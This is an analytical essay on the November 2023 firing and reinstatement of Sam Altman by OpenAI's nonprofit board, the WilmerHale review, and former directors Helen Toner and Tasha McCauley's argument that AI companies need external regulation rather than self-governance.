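# The public case by OpenAI's former directors that AI companies cannot govern themselves

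## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of November 2023

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that then controlled the company removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later the directors agreed to take him back, and most of them gave up their seats. In May 2024, two of those who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued publicly that AI companies cannot govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement, responded within days with a different interpretation of the same events.

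Self-governance here means that a company restrains itself through its own board, structure, committees and commitments, with no outside body able to compel it. Altman gave an example in June 2023, when he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark after his return, in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. External regulation means rules that a public authority sets and enforces, including duties to report, undergo audits or submit to tests. Under American drug law, for example, a manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has examined the trials and approved it, regardless of what the manufacturer's own board thinks.

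### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit and pledged $1 billion to it. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its mission was to make sure that such systems benefit all of humanity. OpenAI said that only about $130 million of the pledge ever arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published in the week after the firing.

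In March 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal form struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to the charity. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. But it later loosened the rule. The Economist noted that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year starting in 2025, which would double it in about four years.

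The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, as in a decision about payouts, only directors without a financial stake could vote.

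Unlike investors in most start-ups, OpenAI's investors had no seats on the board and could not vote directors out. Three days after the firing, Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat, and neither did the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Andreessen Horowitz. Directors of an ordinary company owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of loyalty, to the company and its shareholders, whereas OpenAI's charter stated a duty to humanity instead. The nonprofit board also decided whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision could affect a lot of money, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI.

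The board chose its own members. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The Economist concluded that the board had been answerable only to itself throughout, which is nearly right but leaves out charity law. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a later appeal against loosening the charity's control, pointed out that the nonprofit had a legally enforceable duty to favour the public's interests over investors'. A state attorney general could in principle have acted on that duty, but none had any part in the decision to remove Altman or in the deal that restored him, so in practice the whole episode was self-governance.

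What investors did have was the money itself and, in Microsoft's case, the computers. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that investors had little say on paper and a great deal in fact, because the company could not run without their capital. (The arrangement no longer exists. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that the law requires to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.)

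### The six directors

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had helped found OpenAI and worked there. Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors, who worked elsewhere and held no equity in OpenAI.

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in 2018, before the capped-profit company existed. Toner joined in September 2021. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, and had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at the foundation Open Philanthropy. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment, Altman praised her understanding of AI around the world and her "emphasis on safety". D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and also had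 his own AI venture, Poe (Fortune, 2023). He was independent in the sense that he held no stake in OpenAI, though he had other interests in the AI market.

Three other directors, the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd, had left before the firing, and nobody had replaced them. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman, which gave them a majority on the remaining board of six. A board of nine would have required a fifth vote.

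### From the firing to the return

Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Brockman, who as chair would normally have called any board meeting, wrote afterwards that he had not known about this one. In a brief public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that the board had carried out a "deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", hindering its ability to do its job. The statement gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated, and Toner did not explain the directors' reasons at length until May 2024.

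The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had almost no warning. Confino, citing Axios, reports that he learned of the decision a minute before the public did, while The Economist reports that he heard a few minutes before Altman. Either way, Microsoft received notice but no chance to object.

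Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* that by Sunday morning investors were working to reverse the decision. Thrive Capital, a venture firm with a large stake in OpenAI, led the effort. Altman came to the company's headquarters that day to negotiate, and Murati, whom the directors had just appointed chief executive, pushed to rehire him and Brockman in some capacity. The directors refused. On Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

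Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that hundreds of OpenAI employees were threatening to follow them. Microsoft had committed to hiring anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come, and it offered to match their pay. Employees who disliked the board's decision could already protest or look for other jobs, but now nearly the whole workforce could leave together. They would work under the same leaders at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power.

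The employees made that threat in an open letter on Monday 20 November. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted the text when nearly 500 people had signed. The signatories wrote that the directors had shown they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, had never supplied written evidence for their allegations despite many requests for specifics, and had negotiated in bad faith. They also reported that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The remark outraged people who had spent years building the company, though it was coherent under the 2019 structure, because the directors owed their duty to the mission and the company was a means to it.

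The letter demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise the signatories might leave for Microsoft, and would do so "imminently". The usual count is 745 signatures out of 770 employees. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, put the figure at 747 by the end of Monday. Both figures are about 97% of the staff.

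Sutskever, who had voted for the removal on Friday and defended it at an all-staff meeting, was one of the signatories. On Monday he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. According to The Irish Times, the remaining directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, were still willing on Monday to test whether the employees would really quit, while venture investors looked into legal action to force a reversal. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, had already called on Shear to step down.

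The two sides reached an agreement in principle late on Tuesday 21 November, and OpenAI announced it early the next morning. Altman would return as chief executive under a three-person board of Summers, D'Angelo and Taylor, who would chair it. The handover became formal on 29 November, in messages from Altman and Taylor to the staff. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft, which had previously had no representation on the board, gained a non-voting observer. Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened, and in December he and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out.

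The deal gave the employees most of what they had asked for in their letter. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs, and Taylor, whom the letter had named, became chair. But D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs at that point. Altman also agreed to an inquiry into his conduct.

The two newcomers, Taylor and Summers, had no part in the firing. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and chaired the board of Twitter. Summers, an economist, had been US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard. Both had been involved in the crisis, however. In his message of 29 November, Altman thanked them, along with Hurd and the Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky, for putting their lives on hold that week to support the mission.

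### Who stood to gain or lose money

Many employees had money at stake at the time of the firing. OpenAI had been negotiating a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy shares from existing holders, mostly staff. Fortune (2023) reported in October, a month before the firing, that the talks valued the company at $86 billion. That was almost three times the April valuation of $29 billion reported in GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*. Shares in a private company are hard to sell outside such an offer.

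The share sale was in its final stages when the directors fired Altman. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that Thrive Capital was leading it and had expected to close as early as the following month. The deal resumed after Altman returned, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the planned purchase was for up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. The sale went ahead early in 2024, after a delay that Gulf News attributed to the ouster.

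These facts show that the signatories had a financial interest in Altman's return, but not why any particular person signed the letter. If nearly everyone had carried out the threat to leave for Microsoft, their OpenAI shares would have lost much of their value and the tender offer would probably have collapsed. The signatories therefore stood to gain much less, if anything, from following Altman to Microsoft than from his return to OpenAI.

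Fortune (2023), citing people familiar with the deal, reported that Microsoft's January 2023 investment entitled it to nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its money, up to a cap. Much of Microsoft's contribution was computing time on its own cloud service rather than cash. The $13 billion that press reports in November 2023 often gave as its investment was the total it had promised. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes a Microsoft filing showing that the company had paid in $11.6 billion by September 2025, so it cannot have paid in more than that by the time of the firing.

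A collapse of OpenAI would have put this investment at risk, but Microsoft, unlike the other investors, could limit its losses by hiring OpenAI's staff. Nadella said during the crisis that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked there or at OpenAI. Microsoft's share price fell by nearly 3% on the news of the firing, then rose by more than 2%, to a record, after the company hired Altman. Several venture investors considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero.

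D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held no OpenAI equity, so they had no shares to sell in the tender offer. But the charity they governed owned about 2% of the commercial company's equity, according to 2023 figures compiled in Not For Private Gain, and had the right to all profits above the investors' caps. That right might one day be worth more than everything else in the structure, or nothing if OpenAI never earned enough to reach the caps.

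## First statements and the WilmerHale review, November 2023 to March 2024

The directors who removed Altman gave the public one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and for six months they added very little. Toner formally resigned on 29 November. In posts on X that day, she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that she and her colleagues were not trying to slow OpenAI's work. She expected people to say much more about the episode, but for the time being she pointed to the independent review that the incoming directors had promised.

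### Toner's first interview

Toner spoke to the Wall Street Journal a week later, on 7 December, in an interview that Kanebridge News reprinted as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She said the directors had fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him, not because of safety. She argued that this was consistent with their duty to ensure that OpenAI built AI responsibly. Her reasoning seems to be that outside directors learn much of what they know about a company from its chief executive, so if they can't believe him, they can't check much else, including safety.

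Others had already denied that a dispute over safety had led to Altman's firing. OpenAI's management told staff in an internal memo, which Axios obtained, that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance". Shear, the directors' second interim chief executive, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Toner also explained the remark that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission", which the employees' open letter had attributed to the directors. She had made it herself, in reply to a lawyer for OpenAI. By her account, the lawyer claimed that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, and that the law therefore required them to resign immediately. This argument would have been stronger at an ordinary company, and Toner took it as an "intimidation tactic". She said she meant that the mission did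 not by definition depend on OpenAI's survival, and that the directors had worked hard to keep the company going.

Toner revealed almost nothing about the events behind the firing. She declined to explain in any detail why she and three others had voted to remove Altman, to answer questions about her dealings with him, or to say whether she would have done anything differently. Al-Sibai, covering the interview for Futurism, found her fairly open about the logistics but terse about the reasoning.

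Toner gave the Journal no reason for holding back, but there are some likely ones. A lawyer had recently told her that she might be breaking the law. Directors generally owe their company confidentiality, and resigning doesn't free them to disclose what they learned on the board. An inquiry was also about to begin, and arguing her case in the newspapers first would have made her easier to discredit as a witness. People familiar with the directors' thinking told the Journal that a series of actions had slowly worn away the directors' trust in Altman. That complaint may also have been hard to explain, since any one of the actions could look trivial on its own.

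While the directors stayed silent, other people offered explanations. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI backer, wrote during the crisis that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed the benefits of AI. Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Toner had been an active member and told the Journal that she and the community had both changed considerably since 2014. McCauley had ties to organisations that promote it. By December, the Journal was describing Toner as a symbol of the tension between AI safety advocates and people who put technological progress first. In the same article, she denied that safety had been the reason for Altman's firing.

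### When to believe a company's promises

Toner had written about the credibility of such promises in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for policymakers co-authored with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she worked, published it in October 2023, shortly before the firing. The paper starts from the difficulty of knowing what governments and companies intend to do with AI. A company that plans to cut corners can announce that it puts safety first just as easily as one that means it.

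Their answer was to look for costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will lose political standing, reputation or money if it backs down or fails to carry out a promise or threat. Suppose a company promises not to release a model until outside experts have tested it, and skipping the tests would bring in an extra $50 million. Outsiders have little reason to rely on the promise if breaking it would cost the company $5 million in lost goodwill, but good reason if the company would forfeit a $100 million bond.

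Toner and her co-authors described four ways of making a signal costly:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience that can punish the sender for breaking it. A company might publicly commit to testing its models.
- Sunk costs are built into the commitment from the start. Examples include large investments in testing facilities, and licensing and registration requirements for algorithms.
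- Installment costs fall in the future, as when a company accepts continuing verification of its AI systems or has to keep accounting for the chips in its data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them later. A company that invests in models whose workings people can interpret may eventually benefit from them commercially.

The paper included case studies of military AI and of governments' efforts to promote democratic values through AI. Its third, on private companies, caused the trouble at OpenAI. It compared OpenAI's publication of a "system card" for GPT-4 with its rival Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude.

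The system card described GPT-4's risks and the testing OpenAI had used to assess them. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers had received it well, but that it was less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview" and had built it on GPT-3.5, a model its customers already used widely. Toner and her co-authors presumed that this was why OpenAI had not felt the need for equally detailed safety testing. But ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, who tried to speed up or get round their own safety and ethics reviews, the kind of race OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. Google created a fast-track "green lane" for releasing products.

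Anthropic, by contrast, held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable product. Toner and her co-authors classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue it could not expect to recover. They thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible and showed that the company wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. Altman told Toner that her public criticism had harmed OpenAI. According to the Journal's sources, he then tried to persuade other directors to remove her.

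The example of Claude is weaker than the theory. Outsiders could not easily tell how much money Anthropic had given up or how close Claude had been to release, so they had to trust Anthropic about some of the cost. Anthropic also decided for itself how long to wait, and a delay of this kind can be sincere and expensive without giving anyone else the power to prolong it.

OpenAI's own structure can be judged by the same standard. When Altman said publicly that the board could fire him, he was describing a constraint on his power. Outsiders could have relied on that constraint only if reversing such a decision would have seriously harmed OpenAI. In the messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff on 29 November, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer through the crisis. If OpenAI had stood by the board's decision, it might have lost nearly its whole workforce.

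### How WilmerHale conducted its review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the board to oversee the review. D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted for the firing, did not sit on it. The committee interviewed several leading law firms and retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, the day after Toner's interview appeared. It chose two of the firm's lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin, to conduct the review.

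OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the previous board, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. It had examined the management and governance issues raised with the previous board and others it identified itself. The committee said it had given the firm the resources and authority it needed, and WilmerHale briefed the committee several times during the review.

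That was a substantial inquiry, much more than the directors had carried out before firing Altman. But it was still self-governance, because WilmerHale was a private firm working for OpenAI, had no power to subpoena witnesses, and reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. A prominent law firm has its own reputation to protect, which is some reason to trust its findings. However, Taylor and Summers recommended what the board should do about those findings and released the only official account of them.

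### What WilmerHale found

Several of WilmerHale's findings support the former directors. The review concluded that their statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and the reasons for it. It also found that a breakdown in trust between them and Altman had led to the firing, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him. They had believed at the time that removing him would ease the company's internal management problems, according to the review.

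Taylor was even more generous to the previous board on a call with reporters, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). He said the review had found that the board acted in good faith, a conclusion missing from OpenAI's written summary. He also said trust had broken down between the board and both Altman and Brockman, whereas the summary describes a breakdown only with Altman.

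WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had carried out the firing. It found that they had rushed it, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to address their concerns, and that they had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. The Journal had reported in December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the employees' willingness to leave had surprised the directors. This is a serious failing, because a board that can't keep a company running after dismissing its chief executive will struggle to make the dismissal last.

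One finding that helped Altman was WilmerHale's conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can have good grounds for dismissing a chief executive without being obliged to do so. Together with the finding that the board had discretion to fire Altman, this means the directors were free to fire him or keep him, but it doesn't settle which choice was better.

WilmerHale also found that the board had not fired Altman over concerns about safety, security, the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This matched what Toner had said about safety and pace in November and December. The finding was disputed only in May, when Taylor and Summers cited it against Toner and McCauley. Its wording leaves open whether Altman had misled the board about safety.

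OpenAI published these findings in a six-paragraph summary attached to a news release about its leadership and new directors. It did not publish a full report, and journalists later raised questions about how WilmerHale had delivered its conclusions to the board. Readers could not check those conclusions because the summary doesn't describe any incident that damaged the directors' trust, quote any witness or document, or explain what standard WilmerHale used to decide whether Altman's conduct mandated removal.

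Companies often have good reasons to keep such material private, since publishing it can expose witnesses who spoke in confidence, waive legal privilege and give evidence to people who are suing. But secrecy also made the board's endorsement of Altman a cheap signal in the sense of *Decoding Intentions*. If the underlying evidence had been damaging to him, the public could not have learned this from the summary, and the directors would have risked little by endorsing him anyway.

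### Altman's return to the board and the former directors' reply

After hearing the findings, Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse the November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said. D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, was still on the board and now backed him.

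Altman also regained his board seat, less than four months after giving it up in the November settlement. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Brockman did not return to the board. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) described the announcement as an attempt to move past a tumultuous period.

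The directors adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. They also set up new committees, including one on mission and strategy, and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report wrongdoing. The hotline might have helped the previous board, which had struggled to find out what was happening inside the company. All of these measures depended on the board's willingness to maintain and use them, and none gave a public authority new power over OpenAI.

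Toner and McCauley responded the same day with a short joint statement. They wrote that accountability was important in any company and paramount in one building a technology as potentially world-changing as AGI. They repeated what they had told the investigators, that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. This language was much harsher than "not consistently candid", but they still described no incidents and did not name Altman.

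In March 2024 they also said they hoped the new board would do its job of governing OpenAI and holding it to its mission. Eleven weeks later they argued that no AI company's board could be relied on to restrain the company.

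## The Economist essay of 26 May 2024 and its argument

On 26 May 2024, The Economist published an essay by Toner and McCauley headlined *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI's board cautiously hoping that its structure could become a model for responsible AI development, but that their experience had changed their minds. They defended the decision to dismiss Altman, but spent more of the essay explaining why governments should act.

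OpenAI was already in the news over safety. On 17 May, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), reports emerged that it had dissolved the "superalignment" team it had created in 2023 to study the long-term implications of AI.

Toner and McCauley's argument has five steps:

1. If any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI.
2. OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge of its commercial arm so that the mission would come before profit.
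3. The board could not do its job. Altman's conduct undermined its oversight, and dismissing him did not rescue the arrangement.
4. Self-governance therefore "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".
5. Governments must therefore start building effective regulation now.

OpenAI's structure did put the mission first on paper, and nobody disputes that the directors failed to make Altman's removal last. The difficulties are in the argument's steps from one company to all AI companies, from a complaint about honesty to a conclusion about profit, and from one board's failure to the need for a regulator.

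### The evidence in the essay

Toner and McCauley wrote that long-standing patterns in Altman's behaviour had weakened the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety procedures. They added that several senior leaders had privately told the directors that he had created a "toxic culture of lying" and had behaved in ways that amounted to psychological abuse. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) gave these allegations prominence. But Toner and McCauley did not name the leaders or describe any incidents, and Toner gave examples only in a podcast interview two days later. They complained, fairly, that OpenAI had released few specifics from the WilmerHale review, though readers of the essay could not check their claims either.

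They also thought that events since Altman's return boded ill for OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance", because he had regained his board seat and senior safety staff had left. The departures continued after the essay. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, wrote that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the original board was replaced. Losses on this scale suggest that the company's priorities had shifted. They are weaker evidence that profit contributed to the board's defeat in November 2023, because staff who sympathised with the board might have left whatever the reason for its defeat.

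### Whether OpenAI was the best case

One company's failure can be evidence about a whole industry. Political scientists use the term "most-likely case" for one in which a theory should succeed if it succeeds anywhere. If the theory fails there, that is a reason to doubt it elsewhere. For this inference to work, OpenAI must have been the strongest example of self-governance, and whatever defeated its board must threaten other companies too.

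OpenAI's legal structure was strong, since it kept investors off the board. Even Microsoft's president had praised the nonprofit form, according to The Economist. Anthropic, the obvious rival, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial interest in the company and growing power over it. But Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, described a paper that found a "kill switch" in Anthropic's arrangements, which reportedly lets a supermajority of investors remove the people responsible for guarding the mission. The same paper concluded that OpenAI's structure was particularly hard to unwind because of its nonprofit origins.

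OpenAI had an unusually protective structure, but its board was depleted. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, judged that the board had limited experience and diversity, had apparently been unable to replace three departed members, and had too few corporate heavyweights to understand Microsoft and manage the relationship with it. So Toner and McCauley went too far when they wrote, in a passage that Channel Futures quoted, that self-governance had failed "even with every advantage".

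The former directors could reply that depleted boards are one way self-governance goes wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI could force it to fill the empty seats or block its choice of directors. Banking supervisors in the euro area, by contrast, can reject a director they consider unsuitable.

Even if OpenAI was the best case, it was only one case. To calculate how much one failure should count, suppose self-governance under OpenAI's conditions survives some unknown fraction of serious tests, and someone with no prior opinion treats every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before any test, they would see a 10% chance that it survives more than nine tests in ten. After one failure, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers that chance to 1%. For someone who initially expected it to survive nine tests in ten on average, the chance might fall from about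 61% to about 26%, assuming a Beta(9,1) distribution for their initial view. A single failure can therefore greatly weaken a claim that self-governance is reliable without ruling out that it often works.

Toner and McCauley's argument depended only on the claim that self-governance is unreliable. Their headline was broader than their text, in which they praised genuine private efforts to develop AI responsibly and limited their verdict to "self-governance mechanisms like those employed by OpenAI". They wanted regulation as well as self-restraint because they thought nobody could hold a company to its promises without outside oversight.

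### Candour and profit

The essay's conclusion is about profit, though its evidence about Altman mostly concerns his honesty. Toner and McCauley gave no example of Altman misleading the board to make money. When the directors fired him in November 2023, they cited his lack of candour and, according to a law journal article by Fan and Nguyen, said the board "no longer has confidence" in his ability to lead. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's finances were not the reason for the firing, and Altman had told the US Senate that he held no equity in the company. The head of a charity with no investors could mislead its trustees in the same way.

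Profit might still have influenced his conduct indirectly. A chief executive racing competitors to market has reason to tell cautious directors as little as possible, even if he owns no shares. This is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence for it.

The case is stronger if it rests on the reversal of the firing. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but people with a great deal of money at stake helped to undo the decision within five days. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker. This argument would hold even if Altman hadn't lied and the directors had misjudged him, because a board that can dismiss a chief executive only when investors and staff agree is not an independent check on them.

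Oddly, Toner and McCauley mostly left readers to infer this version. They did not mention Microsoft, the employees' letter or the pending share sale.

The former directors' evidence about Altman's honesty does support regulation, but for a reason that has little to do with profit incentives. After the essay appeared, Toner said that the four who fired Altman "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). Gary Marcus connected this to safety in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that if OpenAI ever develops a dangerous system, the directors can't deal with it unless they can trust what Altman tells them. A regulator with the power to demand documents and punish false answers would depend less on his honesty than outside directors do.

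### How money could have undone the board

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes much of the mechanism that Toner and McCauley left out. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who in 2017 used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $120 because it plans to save money by polluting a river. A shareholder might gladly give up $20 to keep the river clean. But she is one of thousands and can't decide the outcome, so if she refuses the offer she may lose the $20 and get a dirty river anyway. She sells, and so do the others. Directors who want to keep control can foresee this, so they adopt the polluting strategy themselves. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise share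 value.

Hart and Zingales suggested moving power away from shareholders, for instance to an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had done more or less that, and its board still lost. The Harvard chapter attributes the defeat to "superstakeholders", people and firms that a company depends on and that also hold a large stake in its future profits. The founders' safeguards against shareholders did not protect the mission from OpenAI's superstakeholders, which were its employees, whom it paid partly in equity, and Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier.

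The employees' financial interest in Altman's return is well documented, but it is much less clear whether money moved them to sign the letter. Toner herself later gave other reasons in Windows Central's *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse*, saying that employees had heard the company would fail without Altman, and that some who did not especially want him back feared retaliation once his return looked likely. Fear that the company would fail is hard to separate from money, since a failed company's shares are worth nothing, but anyone who cared about the work would feel it too. Fear of retaliation has more to do with Altman's power than with profit.

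Hart and Zingales's shareholder also helps to explain why nearly everyone signed. Once hundreds of colleagues had signed, an employee with doubts about Altman could not save the board by refusing, and might suffer for it. About 97% of the staff could therefore have signed even if some of them were not convinced. This is an inference from the theory, though it fits what Toner said about fear.

OpenAI also clearly depends on Microsoft's cloud. GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat* described Microsoft as joining Altman's campaign to get his job back. But Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's employees was enough to put pressure on the directors, so it did not have to withhold any computing power. OpenAI could do little to stop employees from accepting, because California, where it is based, enforces almost no agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

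Nothing in the public record by May 2024 suggested that money had influenced the votes of Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo. They backed down when the company they controlled was about to lose nearly all its staff. The 2019 structure had kept the independent directors from profiting, but it couldn't stop employees from leaving.

The record also did not show that the employees would have behaved differently if they had owned no equity. Staff at a theatre company or a university department can threaten to walk out when a popular leader is removed, even though none of them expects to get rich. Toner and McCauley's conclusion about profit depends on the employees' motives, and the evidence on those is mixed.

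The Harvard chapter does strengthen the former directors' case in another respect. It argues that AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies, so Anthropic will probably drift towards profit too. If that is right, OpenAI's experience applies to other companies because they share this dependence, whether or not OpenAI was the best case for self-governance.

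### Poor execution

Many observers blamed the directors. IMD, a Swiss business school, saw an "air of desperate amateurishness" in a week that produced two interim chief executives. WilmerHale had criticised the directors' haste. MacLellan (2023) quoted a governance specialist, Lenkov, who said that a board with OpenAI's mission needed a Plan C as well as a Plan B.

This criticism also weakens the argument about profit. Employees who thought that four directors had removed a successful leader for no stated reason had good grounds to sign the employees' letter, whatever their shares were worth. If the directors had given the staff a written account of Altman's conduct, supported by the senior leaders who had complained about him, and had lined up a successor who wanted the job, they might have kept enough of the workforce to survive. Nobody can know, but the revolt is evidence about profit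 only to the extent that employees would have revolted even after a good explanation.

Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas made a related criticism in *We need to democratize AI*, published within days of Altman's return. They argued that the directors were so easily "steamrolled" because the board lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. This was partly because it lacked deliberative accountability, the requirement that decision-makers give reasons for their decisions. On this view, a board that explains its decisions can expect even people who would lose by them to obey.

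After the essay, Toner defended the directors' secrecy by saying they had feared what Altman would do if he found out about their plans. That explains why they gave no warning, but not why they said so little to the staff in the days after they fired him, when he already knew.

It is normal for directors to make mistakes. OpenAI's independent directors had other jobs, while the chief executive, staff and investors they faced were focused on the company full-time. A safeguard that works only when part-time outsiders handle a crisis almost perfectly is too unreliable for a technology that its own developers call dangerous. Regulators make mistakes too, but they usually get another chance, whereas OpenAI's directors had only one attempt. When a court overturns a badly reasoned order, the agency keeps its powers and can issue a better one.

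This answer preserves the claim that self-governance is unreliable by partly blaming inexperience and bad planning, whereas Toner and McCauley blamed profit.

### A better structure instead of a regulator

If the 2019 structure failed, OpenAI could have tried a stronger one. Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, studied American agencies that are partly insulated from the president to work out what that might involve. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can't dismiss them without cause. The bank also funds itself with interest on government securities. A president who wants an economic boom before an election therefore has few ways to force the bank to create one.

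OpenAI's internal safety bodies had no such protection in October 2024. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass concerns on to the company's leaders and board. According to Caputo, the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, the members rotated every year, and no rule protected them from removal. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. To oversee the chief executive, the directors thus depended on information from people he had chosen.

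Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to these bodies, that their members be protected from dismissal, and that they have separate funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. If these arrangements had existed in 2023, the directors could have checked what Altman told them about safety with people he couldn't dismiss. They might then have explained the firing more convincingly, or found it unnecessary.

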